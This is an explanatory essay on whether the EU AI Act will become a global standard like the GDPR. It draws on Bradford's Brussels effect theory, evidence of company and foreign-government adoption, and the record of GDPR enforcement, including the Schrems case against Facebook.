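# The EU AI Act as the "GDPR of AI": global standard or cautionary tale

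## The two laws and the theory behind the comparison

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. Politicians, lawyers and lobbyists often call it the "GDPR of AI", after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Supporters mean that the AI Act will set rules for the world, as they believe the GDPR did for privacy, while critics mean that the EU will repeat the GDPR's failings, above all its costs for companies and its weak enforcement. Both views depend on an interpretation of the GDPR's record, which now covers more than eight years.

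### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation may collect or use such data only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a contract with the person or a legal obligation. It must collect no more data than its stated purpose requires, keep the data secure, and notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach that puts people at risk. Individuals can demand a copy of their data, its correction, its deletion in some circumstances, and a version they can take to another service.

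Companies may send personal data out of the EU only under certain conditions. This is easiest when the European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued an adequacy decision, which declares that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data to that country freely, which gives foreign governments a reason to bring their laws close to the GDPR.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Article 83 caps their fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

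### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR gives people rights against anyone who handles their data, whereas the AI Act follows EU product-safety law, such as the rules for toys or lifts, and mostly sets duties for the companies that build and sell AI systems. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the product-safety model is too limited to protect fundamental rights, so the Act could even undermine them if it succeeded worldwide.

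The duties grow with the risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including manipulative techniques that cause serious harm and "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. From 2 December 2026, a July 2026 amendment adds AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers break this new ban if they design a system to produce such material or fail to take reasonable precautions where such output is foreseeable and reproducible, while users break it only if they use a system to produce it.

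Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone systems with sensitive uses; the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must have it pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. Depending on the product, the provider does the assessment itself or pays an outside body to do it.

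Transparency duties also apply to much lower-risk systems. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must label deepfakes. Providers of generative AI must also mark their output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a separate chapter. Their providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and take measures to comply with EU copyright law, as the consultancy Software Improvement Group sets out. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises this part of the law.

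In July 2026, the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
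| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

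The high-risk duties, the core of the Act, therefore bind nobody yet, and they will take effect gradually. Under the AI Omnibus, if a type and model of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its provider may keep selling it without new obligations as long as its design stays essentially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

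Like the GDPR, the AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling for banned practices is €35 million or 7%, according to the text of Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives ceilings of €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers to a regulator; small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts in each category. Providers of general-purpose models also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3%, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. News reports usually give the 7% figure, which is well above the GDPR's 4%, but for nearly all the violations a company would ordinarily commit, the AI Act's ceiling is 3% or less.

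### Where the comparison came from

The comparison with the GDPR predates the AI Act. At the G20 summit in Japan in June 2019, then German chancellor Angela Merkel said the next Commission should deliver "regulation similar to the General Data Protection Regulation" so that AI serves humanity (EPIC, *At G-20, Merkel Calls for Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2019). A Politico article that summer began by predicting that AI would be "the next GDPR" (reposted in Gerd Leonhard, *The European Commission takes aim at AI*, 2019). In November, Ursula von der Leyen, about to take office as Commission president, made the idea part of the Commission's programme, telling the European Parliament that the EU had "set the pattern for the world" with the GDPR and had to do the same with artificial intelligence (*Speech by President-elect von der Leyen in the European Parliament Plenary*, 2019).

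The hostile reading appeared in the same months, before anyone had drafted an AI law. On 23 October 2019 a German government commission on data ethics published recommendations for regulating algorithms. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied that day in ITIF's *German Recommendations for AI Regulation Will Have a Chilling Effect* (2019) that the GDPR already burdened businesses with impractical requirements and that another layer would discourage them from using AI. A day later Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, took the same recommendations as a preview of global rules, reasoning that German ideas had shaped the GDPR and that the GDPR was now influencing policy worldwide.

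The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 21 May 2024 and announced that the Act "can set a global standard for AI regulation". The Council of the EU's *Timeline* still includes that line. The word "can" makes this forecast about AI more cautious than von der Leyen's boast about the GDPR. The theory behind the forecast comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

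### Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect

Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article of that name in the *Northwestern University Law Review* and expanded the argument into a book, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World* (2020). She modeled the term on an older American idea, the "California effect", in which carmakers built cars for the whole country to California's strict emission rules. Bradford argues that the EU similarly spreads its rules worldwide, without treaties or threats. A company must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and if a single product line is cheaper than two, it follows those rules everywhere. The book applies this argument to competition policy, chemicals, food, online hate speech and data protection.

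The argument has five conditions, and the GDPR illustrates all of them.

The market must be large enough that companies would rather obey than leave. The EU has about 450 million residents, and Google or Meta would lose a lot of revenue by withdrawing over a privacy rule. A business with few European customers may decide to leave. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in the EU.

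The regulator must be able to write detailed rules and punish companies that ignore them. Every member state has a data protection authority, which can impose fines large enough to worry a multinational. However, under the one-stop-shop rule, a single country's authority leads most cross-border cases.

The rules must also be strict, because a company that meets the toughest standard usually meets milder ones too, and a lax standard would change nothing abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) add in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's rules need to be stricter than other countries' in only some respects. The GDPR easily met this condition in the United States, which still has no general federal privacy law.

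Another of Bradford's conditions is an inelastic target, one that cannot easily move away. Capital is elastic, since a bank that dislikes European rules can book a trade in Singapore, but consumers mostly stay where they live. The GDPR protects people who are in the EU, so a social network gains little by moving its headquarters or servers elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung apply the same idea to demand, arguing that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and European buyers stop buying it, the market shrinks and companies have more reason to leave.

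The last condition is non-divisibility: the company cannot cheaply split its product or conduct by market. The reasons may be legal, technical or economic, but with privacy they are largely technical. Data on people from many countries passes through the same software, and a company that wants to treat Europeans differently must first work out who they are. Crum considers this relative indivisibility of data flows a major reason for the GDPR's reach. Non-divisibility deserves more attention than the other conditions because it explains why a company would also follow European rules in Brazil, while size, capacity and inelastic targets mostly explain why it obeys them in Europe.

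People use the term "Brussels effect" for several different things. Suppose an Indian company runs a photo app with users in France. It must follow the GDPR for those users, because the law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. This legal duty comes from the GDPR's extraterritorial scope. The de facto Brussels effect occurs if the company also gives its Indian users the same rights, although no law requires it to. The de jure Brussels effect occurs if the Indian parliament passes a law modelled on the GDPR.

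The scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use the term "Brussels effect" loosely. He counts extraterritorial scope as one form of it, along with the adoption of EU standards in international agreements. Extraterritorial scope is better left out, because a company's obedience to EU law under threat of an EU fine is not evidence that market forces spread European rules. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, so a Californian laboratory's compliance in Europe is not evidence of a Brussels effect.

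Bradford's central mechanism is the de facto one, but governments also copy EU laws, and Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes by which this happens. Legislators may think the EU's rules are good and suited to their own aims. The EU may promote its model in international bodies. A matching law at home is easier to pass when companies already follow the EU's rules, because it burdens them less. The EU can also reward countries that adopt similar rules, as it does in privacy through adequacy decisions.

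### How far the GDPR spread

The best-known evidence of a de facto effect comes from the large technology companies. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the core GDPR rights to see, correct, delete and export personal data to its consumer customers worldwide. Apple launched an online tool for downloading personal data for European accounts that same month, and opened it to Americans in October. Crum, drawing on Bradford, makes the broader claim that companies like Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards across their global market.

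That description of the industry is too strong. Apple's five-month gap shows that it could distinguish European accounts from American ones when it wanted to. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was changing its terms for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. Their contracts would move from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which would take them outside the GDPR. Facebook promised the same privacy controls everywhere, but these users could no longer take a complaint to the Irish regulator.

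Company announcements also leave out the millions of ordinary websites that never made one. Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues (2022) studied such websites in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. When someone opens a web page, the page usually contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, visitor statistics or fonts, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. The researchers recorded these third-party requests on more than 110,000 websites for 12 months before the GDPR took effect and six months afterwards. Websites cut their connections to outside technology providers substantially, and the drop extended to sites that the GDPR did not legally bind. This is better evidence for Bradford's mechanism than company announcements, because it measures conduct that no law required. However, the evidence is short-run, and some website owners outside Europe may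 have been reacting to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns, which broke two months before the GDPR took effect.

People usually cite the number of countries with privacy laws as evidence of the de jure effect. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 by March 2025. The total depends on what qualifies. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 144 at about the same time in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

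Neither total measures the GDPR's influence. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 120 countries had one in 2017, the year before the GDPR applied, according to IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*. In Greenleaf's series, 5.4 countries a year have adopted such laws since 2020, compared with an average of 3.3 a year since 1973. But the longer average includes the slow early decades, so the comparison cannot isolate the GDPR's effect.

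The GDPR's influence is easier to see in what the laws contain. Only 12 more countries passed a first privacy law in 2023 and 2024, and Greenleaf, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. In December 2024, for example, Albania's parliament replaced a 2008 law with one that explicitly aligns with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA's map of GDPR-style legislation. But Albania is a candidate for EU membership, and candidates have to adopt EU law whether or not they agree with it. Elsewhere, CEPA says, governments chose European-style rules partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing with Europe.

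Many of the laws credited to the GDPR also differ from it in substance. Crum names the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law among those that the GDPR inspired. Brazil's law closely resembles the GDPR, requiring a legal ground for using personal data and giving individuals similar rights. California's, by contrast, generally lets a business collect personal data without first establishing a legal ground, and residents can tell the business to stop selling their data. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrows much of the GDPR's vocabulary, but it leaves the state wide access to data and requires a government security assessment for some transfers abroad.

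## Whether companies and governments abroad adopt the AI Act's rules

### How a company chooses

A foreign company that sells AI in the EU can sell one compliant product worldwide, make a separate version for Europe, or leave the European market. Only the first option contributes to a de facto Brussels effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung, writing in 2022 about the Commission's proposal for the Act, explain a company's choice between following EU rules everywhere and making a separate EU version by comparing two costs. The cost of differentiation is what the company pays to build and maintain two versions. It is high when a rule affects something developers settle early, such as the training data, because they must then split the product at that point and maintain both versions from there. The cost of non-differentiation is the burden of following EU rules elsewhere, such as extra staff or a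 less useful product.

Suppose a company earns €10 million a year from recruitment software in the EU and €30 million elsewhere. Complying with the AI Act costs €4 million a year, maintaining a second version costs €2 million, and following the EU rules outside the EU costs €1 million.

| Choice (illustrative figures) | Calculation, € million | Annual profit, € million |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant product worldwide | 40 − 4 − 1 | 35 |
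| Separate EU version | 40 − 4 − 2 | 34 |
| Leave the EU | 30 | 30 |

In this example, the company sells one version everywhere. If following the rules abroad cost €3 million instead of €1 million, it would make a separate version for Europe. The €4 million compliance bill does not affect that choice because the company pays it either way, but a bill above €9 million would make it leave the EU. Strictness alone therefore does not lead companies to apply expensive rules abroad.

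Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to voluntarily follow the Act's rules outside the EU for some high-risk systems, a category that would have covered 5–15% of the EU's AI market under the Commission's proposal. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected companies to be more likely to apply some requirements abroad, such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, than others.

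Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written while the Act was a proposal. Engler agrees that manufacturers will probably follow the rules worldwide for AI in physical products, because each variation on a production line costs money. But foreign companies and governments can influence the details of those rules through international standards bodies, which work closely with European ones.

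Engler distinguishes international software platforms from software that serves a local market. LinkedIn's tools for recommending job candidates learn from users across its network, so the company would struggle to isolate a European model. A contractor that builds separate CV-screening models for employers in different countries doesn't have this problem. Engler expects the contractor to keep cheap and useful features, such as performance logs, in all its models, but thinks it might skip costly human oversight and data checks outside Europe.

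Both forecasts depend on how easily a company can make a separate version of its product for the EU. Engler's is more convincing for hiring and education software, because developers already adapt much of it to each customer. Nobody can test either forecast on high-risk systems until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. The evidence from 2026 concerns company disclosures, the marking of AI output and general-purpose models.

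### Companies that cite the Act

In 2026 supporters of the Brussels effect pointed to a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. However, the group of companies that cite the Act is small.

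The study covered 2,973 companies, of which only 13% (about 386) had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it (about 96) had headquarters outside the EU. The evidence for worldwide influence therefore comes from about 3% of the sample, and 35% of these companies (about 34) are American. Hajdari also reports the Foundation's more modest conclusion that the effect "is not yet broad-based" and is strongest where companies have a commercial reason to align.

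Many of these firms may be preparing to obey a law that binds them. Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the Act can apply to companies based outside the EU, so a foreign headquarters does not prove that a company is exempt. To find a Brussels effect, researchers would have to know whether these companies also apply the rules to products they sell only outside the EU, which the reported figures do not show.

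Citing a law is also much easier than following it. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) explains that the Foundation shares its survey data with investors, so citing a well-known law may improve a company's image whether or not its products change.

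### Marking AI-generated content

A change to a product is better evidence of adoption. To comply with the marking duty that took effect in August 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, now puts an invisible watermark in the text they produce. Such watermarks generally alter the choice of words slightly, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Anthropic also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, to images and some other files.

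Anthropic marks AI-generated content wherever it offers Claude, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The text watermark also applies when customers use supported models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Someone in Brazil therefore receives watermarked text just as someone in France does.

Bradford's theory predicts this for a rule that costs companies little to follow. Anthropic says the watermark does not affect the meaning or quality of the text, so using it worldwide should lose the company few sales, while a separate unmarked version would take extra work. The forecasters had considered a related duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that companies would show such labels outside the EU, whereas Engler, writing for Brookings, predicted that most websites would tell visitors everywhere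 when they were talking to a chatbot. An invisible watermark is easier to extend worldwide than these disclosures because users do not notice it.

Anthropic's decision may not be entirely voluntary, however. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an outside contributor's article in The Brussels Times, points out that the AI Act also covers foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU. A company cannot know whether text it generates for a customer in Canada will end up in France. Marking all output is the safest way to comply, so some of what looks like a Brussels effect may result from the Act's extraterritorial scope.

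California's AI Transparency Act could also have influenced the marking of files, but not of text. It took effect in the same week as the EU duty and covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the act applies to images, video and audio but not text, and concludes that it did not prompt the text watermark. Developers were also cooperating on marking images before the EU deadline. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to put Google's SynthID watermark in OpenAI's images. The text watermark is therefore the clearest sign of European influence.

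The watermark's practical value outside Europe is limited for now. Heavy editing or translation can remove it, and a very short passage may be too short to check reliably. Most people who receive watermarked text cannot check it, because Anthropic gives access to its text detector only to certain organisations, including regulators, media and researchers, and to businesses that need it to comply.

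### Who signed the codes

Two voluntary codes help companies comply with the AI Act. A company's signature is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the underlying duties bind companies in the EU whether or not they sign. Signatures do show which companies accept the EU's interpretation of those duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, is on the list. Meta refused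 to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation.

Meta did sign the separate transparency code on marking and labelling AI-generated content in July 2026. Its European policy chief wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) that the code matched an approach to labelling that Meta had announced in February 2024, and warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people. By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Meta's two decisions suggest that it objects to particular obligations more than to European rules in general, and that it accepts obligations more readily when they resemble what it already does.

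The safety chapter could still matter outside Europe because of non-divisibility. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in the EU has also tested it for users in India, if both get the same model. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that developers might make their general-purpose models meet some EU requirements by default because other companies build products on them.

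But these safety practices predate the EU's code. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for testing advanced models in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Independent experts then drafted the code with contributions from industry and others. Crum argues that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. In experimentalist governance, authorities set broad goals, let others try different ways of meeting them, and revise the rules based on the results. This describes the code better than the idea that companies adopted a finished European standard, since some of the code's content came from the companies themselves.

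### Products withheld from Europe

Some companies respond to EU rules by withholding a product from the European market. The most prominent case of 2026 was Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that European users would not get it on iPhones and iPads with that year's software release, but would get it on Macs and the Vision headset.

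Apple blamed its delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that makes the largest technology companies open parts of their systems to rivals. Apple told reporters that it had proposed a special European version but the Commission did not accept it, Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports. According to Techopedia, the Commission replied that Apple had made a "conscious decision" to withhold the product and that nothing in the DMA prevented a launch.

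The case shows that a company with a large European business can separate European customers from the rest, even by type of device, but it does not show that the AI Act keeps products out of Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted that much of the DMA would have little de facto effect abroad because companies could easily limit their changes to Europe. They also suggested that the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, might affect how large companies offer AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

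Privacy law has caused delays too. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU. The dispute was over using Europeans' data for training under the GDPR. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research that also linked slower releases to data protection rules.

For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge why companies had delayed or withheld some of them. Britain is a useful comparison because it kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a delay in both places is unlikely to be caused by the AI Act alone.

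### Laws in other countries

Governments have imitated the AI Act much less than the GDPR. Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, found few imitators around 2025. Peru had two AI laws that followed the European model, though analysts doubted its capacity to enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. But Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, had lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

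Brazil's bill borrows the most recognisable part of the AI Act by sorting AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and sent it to the lower house. Peru went further in September 2025, when its government used a 2023 law to issue detailed rules that ban some uses of AI and set duties for high-risk ones.

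South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. Otherwise, it differs sharply from the AI Act. Bologa notes that developers file a risk review with the science ministry and need no outside audit, and that the authorities do most of their checking after a system is on the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, a tiny fraction of the AI Act's ceilings. The government also offers tax breaks and research funds to Korean AI companies. South Korea has adopted some European categories, but a company that followed only Korean rules would fall far short of the EU's requirements.

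Japan chose a still lighter approach. Its 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use, contains no fines, and leaves companies to follow voluntary guidance. Switzerland decided to make specific changes to existing laws rather than pass a general AI law. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but under the European Economic Area agreement, which commits it to adopt much of the EU's market law. Like Albania's privacy law, Norway's adoption is little evidence of how attractive European rules are to countries that are free to refuse them.

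In the United States, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI comes closest to the European model. It aims to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. State legislators postponed it in 2025, before any company had to comply. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much like the safety chapter of the EU's code. The similarity probably comes more from a shared debate about AI safety than from copying, since California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on such models in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

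Bologa argues that the Act lacks imitators because it combines product-safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated text, and because many governments see more benefit than danger in AI. She also argues that the costs fall too early, because start-ups must pay auditors before they launch anything. That exaggerates the burden, since many providers are allowed to assess their own systems.

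Competition between countries gives governments another reason to write their own rules. Mok points out in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many now want successful domestic AI companies and language models trained on their own languages. A government trying to build a domestic industry has less reason to copy a law that even French and German critics consider too heavy for start-ups. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so copying it does not exempt a country's companies from the Act's requirements in the EU.

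The best reply to Bologa is that it is too early to judge. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that had influenced foreign laws for two decades, whereas the AI Act has been in force only since 2024. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that also divides systems by risk, and Bologa accepts that a major accident could lead other governments to look for a ready-made model. Still, legislators who want to copy the high-risk rules cannot yet study how they work in practice, and the postponement means they must wait longer.

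Almada and Radu, whose criticism of the product-safety model Crum discusses, worry about the effects of the Act spreading. Product-safety law relies on estimates of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. That approach suits faulty lifts better than discrimination or surveillance, where harms may be hard to measure or may build up from many small intrusions. The EU chose this model partly because its treaties give it broad power to regulate the single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. A country that copied the Act without facing that constraint would adopt a compromise it did not need.

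Foreign legislators can avoid this by copying selectively. The version of Brazil's bill that the Senate approved combines risk categories with rights for people affected by AI, including the right to challenge certain decisions. Almada and Radu are less concerned about governments imitating the Act than about companies and the public treating compliance with European technical standards as proof that a system respects people's rights, even in countries that never copied the Act.

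## How the GDPR has been enforced and what the AI Act does differently

Bradford's theory assumes that the EU can punish companies that ignore its rules. The GDPR gives regulators that power, but critics say they use it too slowly and too rarely against the largest companies. *5 years* (Ryan, 2023), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), warns that the EU cannot be a "regulatory superpower" unless it enforces its own laws. Much of the criticism concerns the one-stop-shop, the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases.

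### How a cross-border case works

Suppose a woman in Vienna believes that a social network with its European headquarters in Dublin uses her data unlawfully. If the case runs its full course, it goes through these steps:

1. She complains to the Austrian data protection authority.
2. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the lead authority. This is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), because the company has its main EU base in Ireland.
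3. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including Austria's.
4. Those authorities have four weeks to object, and the DPC can change its draft to satisfy them.
5. If the DPC rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together all the national authorities. The board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and its ruling binds the DPC.
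6. The DPC issues the final decision, with any fine or order to change the company's conduct.
7. The company can appeal to the Irish courts.

Many GDPR complaints never reach a decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission can close a complaint by "amicable resolution", a settlement between the complainant and the company, without deciding whether the company broke the law.

The board's ruling can greatly change the result. In 2021 the DPC proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reports that the DPC raised the fine to €225 million after other regulators and the board intervened.

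Many large cases fall to Ireland because Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there. Low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce attracted many such companies long before the GDPR. Ryan found that eight companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints that reached Ireland. Amazon, which has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, is the main exception among the largest technology companies.

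An early French case shows how much the headquarters rule matters. In January 2019 France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million. The authority could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. Google then moved those decisions to the Irish office, and later complaints of this kind went to Ireland's DPC.

Other authorities can generally intervene only once the lead authority has produced a draft. Ryan states this rule without its exception, an emergency procedure that lets any authority impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway used this procedure against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023.

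### Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook

The largest GDPR fine stems from a complaint made in June 2013, before the GDPR was adopted. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, had just revealed that US agencies could obtain data from large internet companies. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, a Commission decision that let certified American companies receive European data. The regulator refused to investigate because it considered itself bound by that decision. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. That court struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015.

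Schrems submitted a revised complaint that December. By then Facebook was relying on standard contractual clauses, template contracts in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Instead of deciding the complaint, the regulator started a case in the High Court in 2016, naming both Facebook and Schrems as defendants, to have judges examine whether the clauses were valid. The Court of Justice answered in July 2020, in a judgment known as *Schrems II*, that the clauses could be used only where the data would in practice receive protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. It also struck down Privacy Shield, the replacement for Safe Harbour.

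The DPC opened a new inquiry in August 2020. Facebook challenged it in court and lost in May 2021. In July 2022 the DPC sent the other authorities a draft that would have halted the transfers without a fine. Four authorities objected, and in April 2023 the EDPB ruled that the DPC had to impose a fine. The DPC announced the €1.2 billion fine in May 2023, almost ten years after the first complaint.

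The DPC also ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to suspend further transfers within five months. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) summarises the DPC's reasoning that a contract between two companies cannot stop American agencies from obtaining the data, and that Europeans who never learn of the surveillance have no remedy against it. Meta said it would appeal against the fine. But in July 2023, before the deadline, the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for certified American companies, which allowed Meta to continue its transfers on a different legal basis.

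The one-stop-shop explains only a small part of the delay in this case, although critics often cite the case against it. The GDPR did not apply for the first five of the ten years, and the case was in court for about seven years in total. The one-stop-shop's exchange of drafts and objections took ten months. The Irish regulator bears more of the responsibility, since it first refused to investigate and then went to court instead of deciding the complaint. Without the one-stop-shop's objection procedure, Meta would not have been fined.

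### The critics' figures and the regulators' defence

Schrems later founded noyb, a group that brings privacy complaints across Europe. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from EDPB statistics that only 1.3% of cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The rate was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

The 1.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The total includes unfounded complaints and complaints resolved when a company finally sent someone a copy of their data. noyb contrasts the few fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022, but a speeding ticket follows an offence that a camera or police officer has recorded, whereas a complaint is only an allegation. The rate also doesn't reflect the size of fines. Ireland imposes a fine in roughly one case in 400, yet its fines make up more than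 half of the total value across Europe.

noyb replies that the DPC had to be pushed into its biggest fines. Two of noyb's cases against Meta produced almost €1.6 billion, both after the EDPB had intervened, and noyb says that without them there is "not much left". That is an exaggeration. By noyb's own figures Ireland imposed an average of €476 million a year from 2018 to 2023, or about €2.9 billion in all, so about €1.3 billion remains. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that its litigation led to almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines in that period. Enforcement on that scale depended heavily on one small organisation's willingness to spend years in court.

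The corrected figures in ICCL's *5 years* (2023) show that 63% of the 160 measures authorities had taken in cross-border cases by late 2022 were reprimands, which cost a company nothing directly. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counts only 29 fines. Ryan says the DPC closed 83% of its cross-border complaints by amicable resolution, and argues that this breaks EDPB guidelines when the company is a repeat offender or the problem affects many people.

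ICCL's best-known finding is that the EDPB overruled 67% of the Irish DPC's decisions in these investigations and demanded tougher action. ICCL first published 75% and corrected it after the EDPB reclassified a single decision, which moved the figure that far because the DPC had completed fewer than ten. A decision can also count as overruled when other authorities disagreed with only part of it, as in the Facebook case, where they accepted that the transfers were unlawful. The small number of completed investigations is a more serious criticism of the DPC than the percentage.

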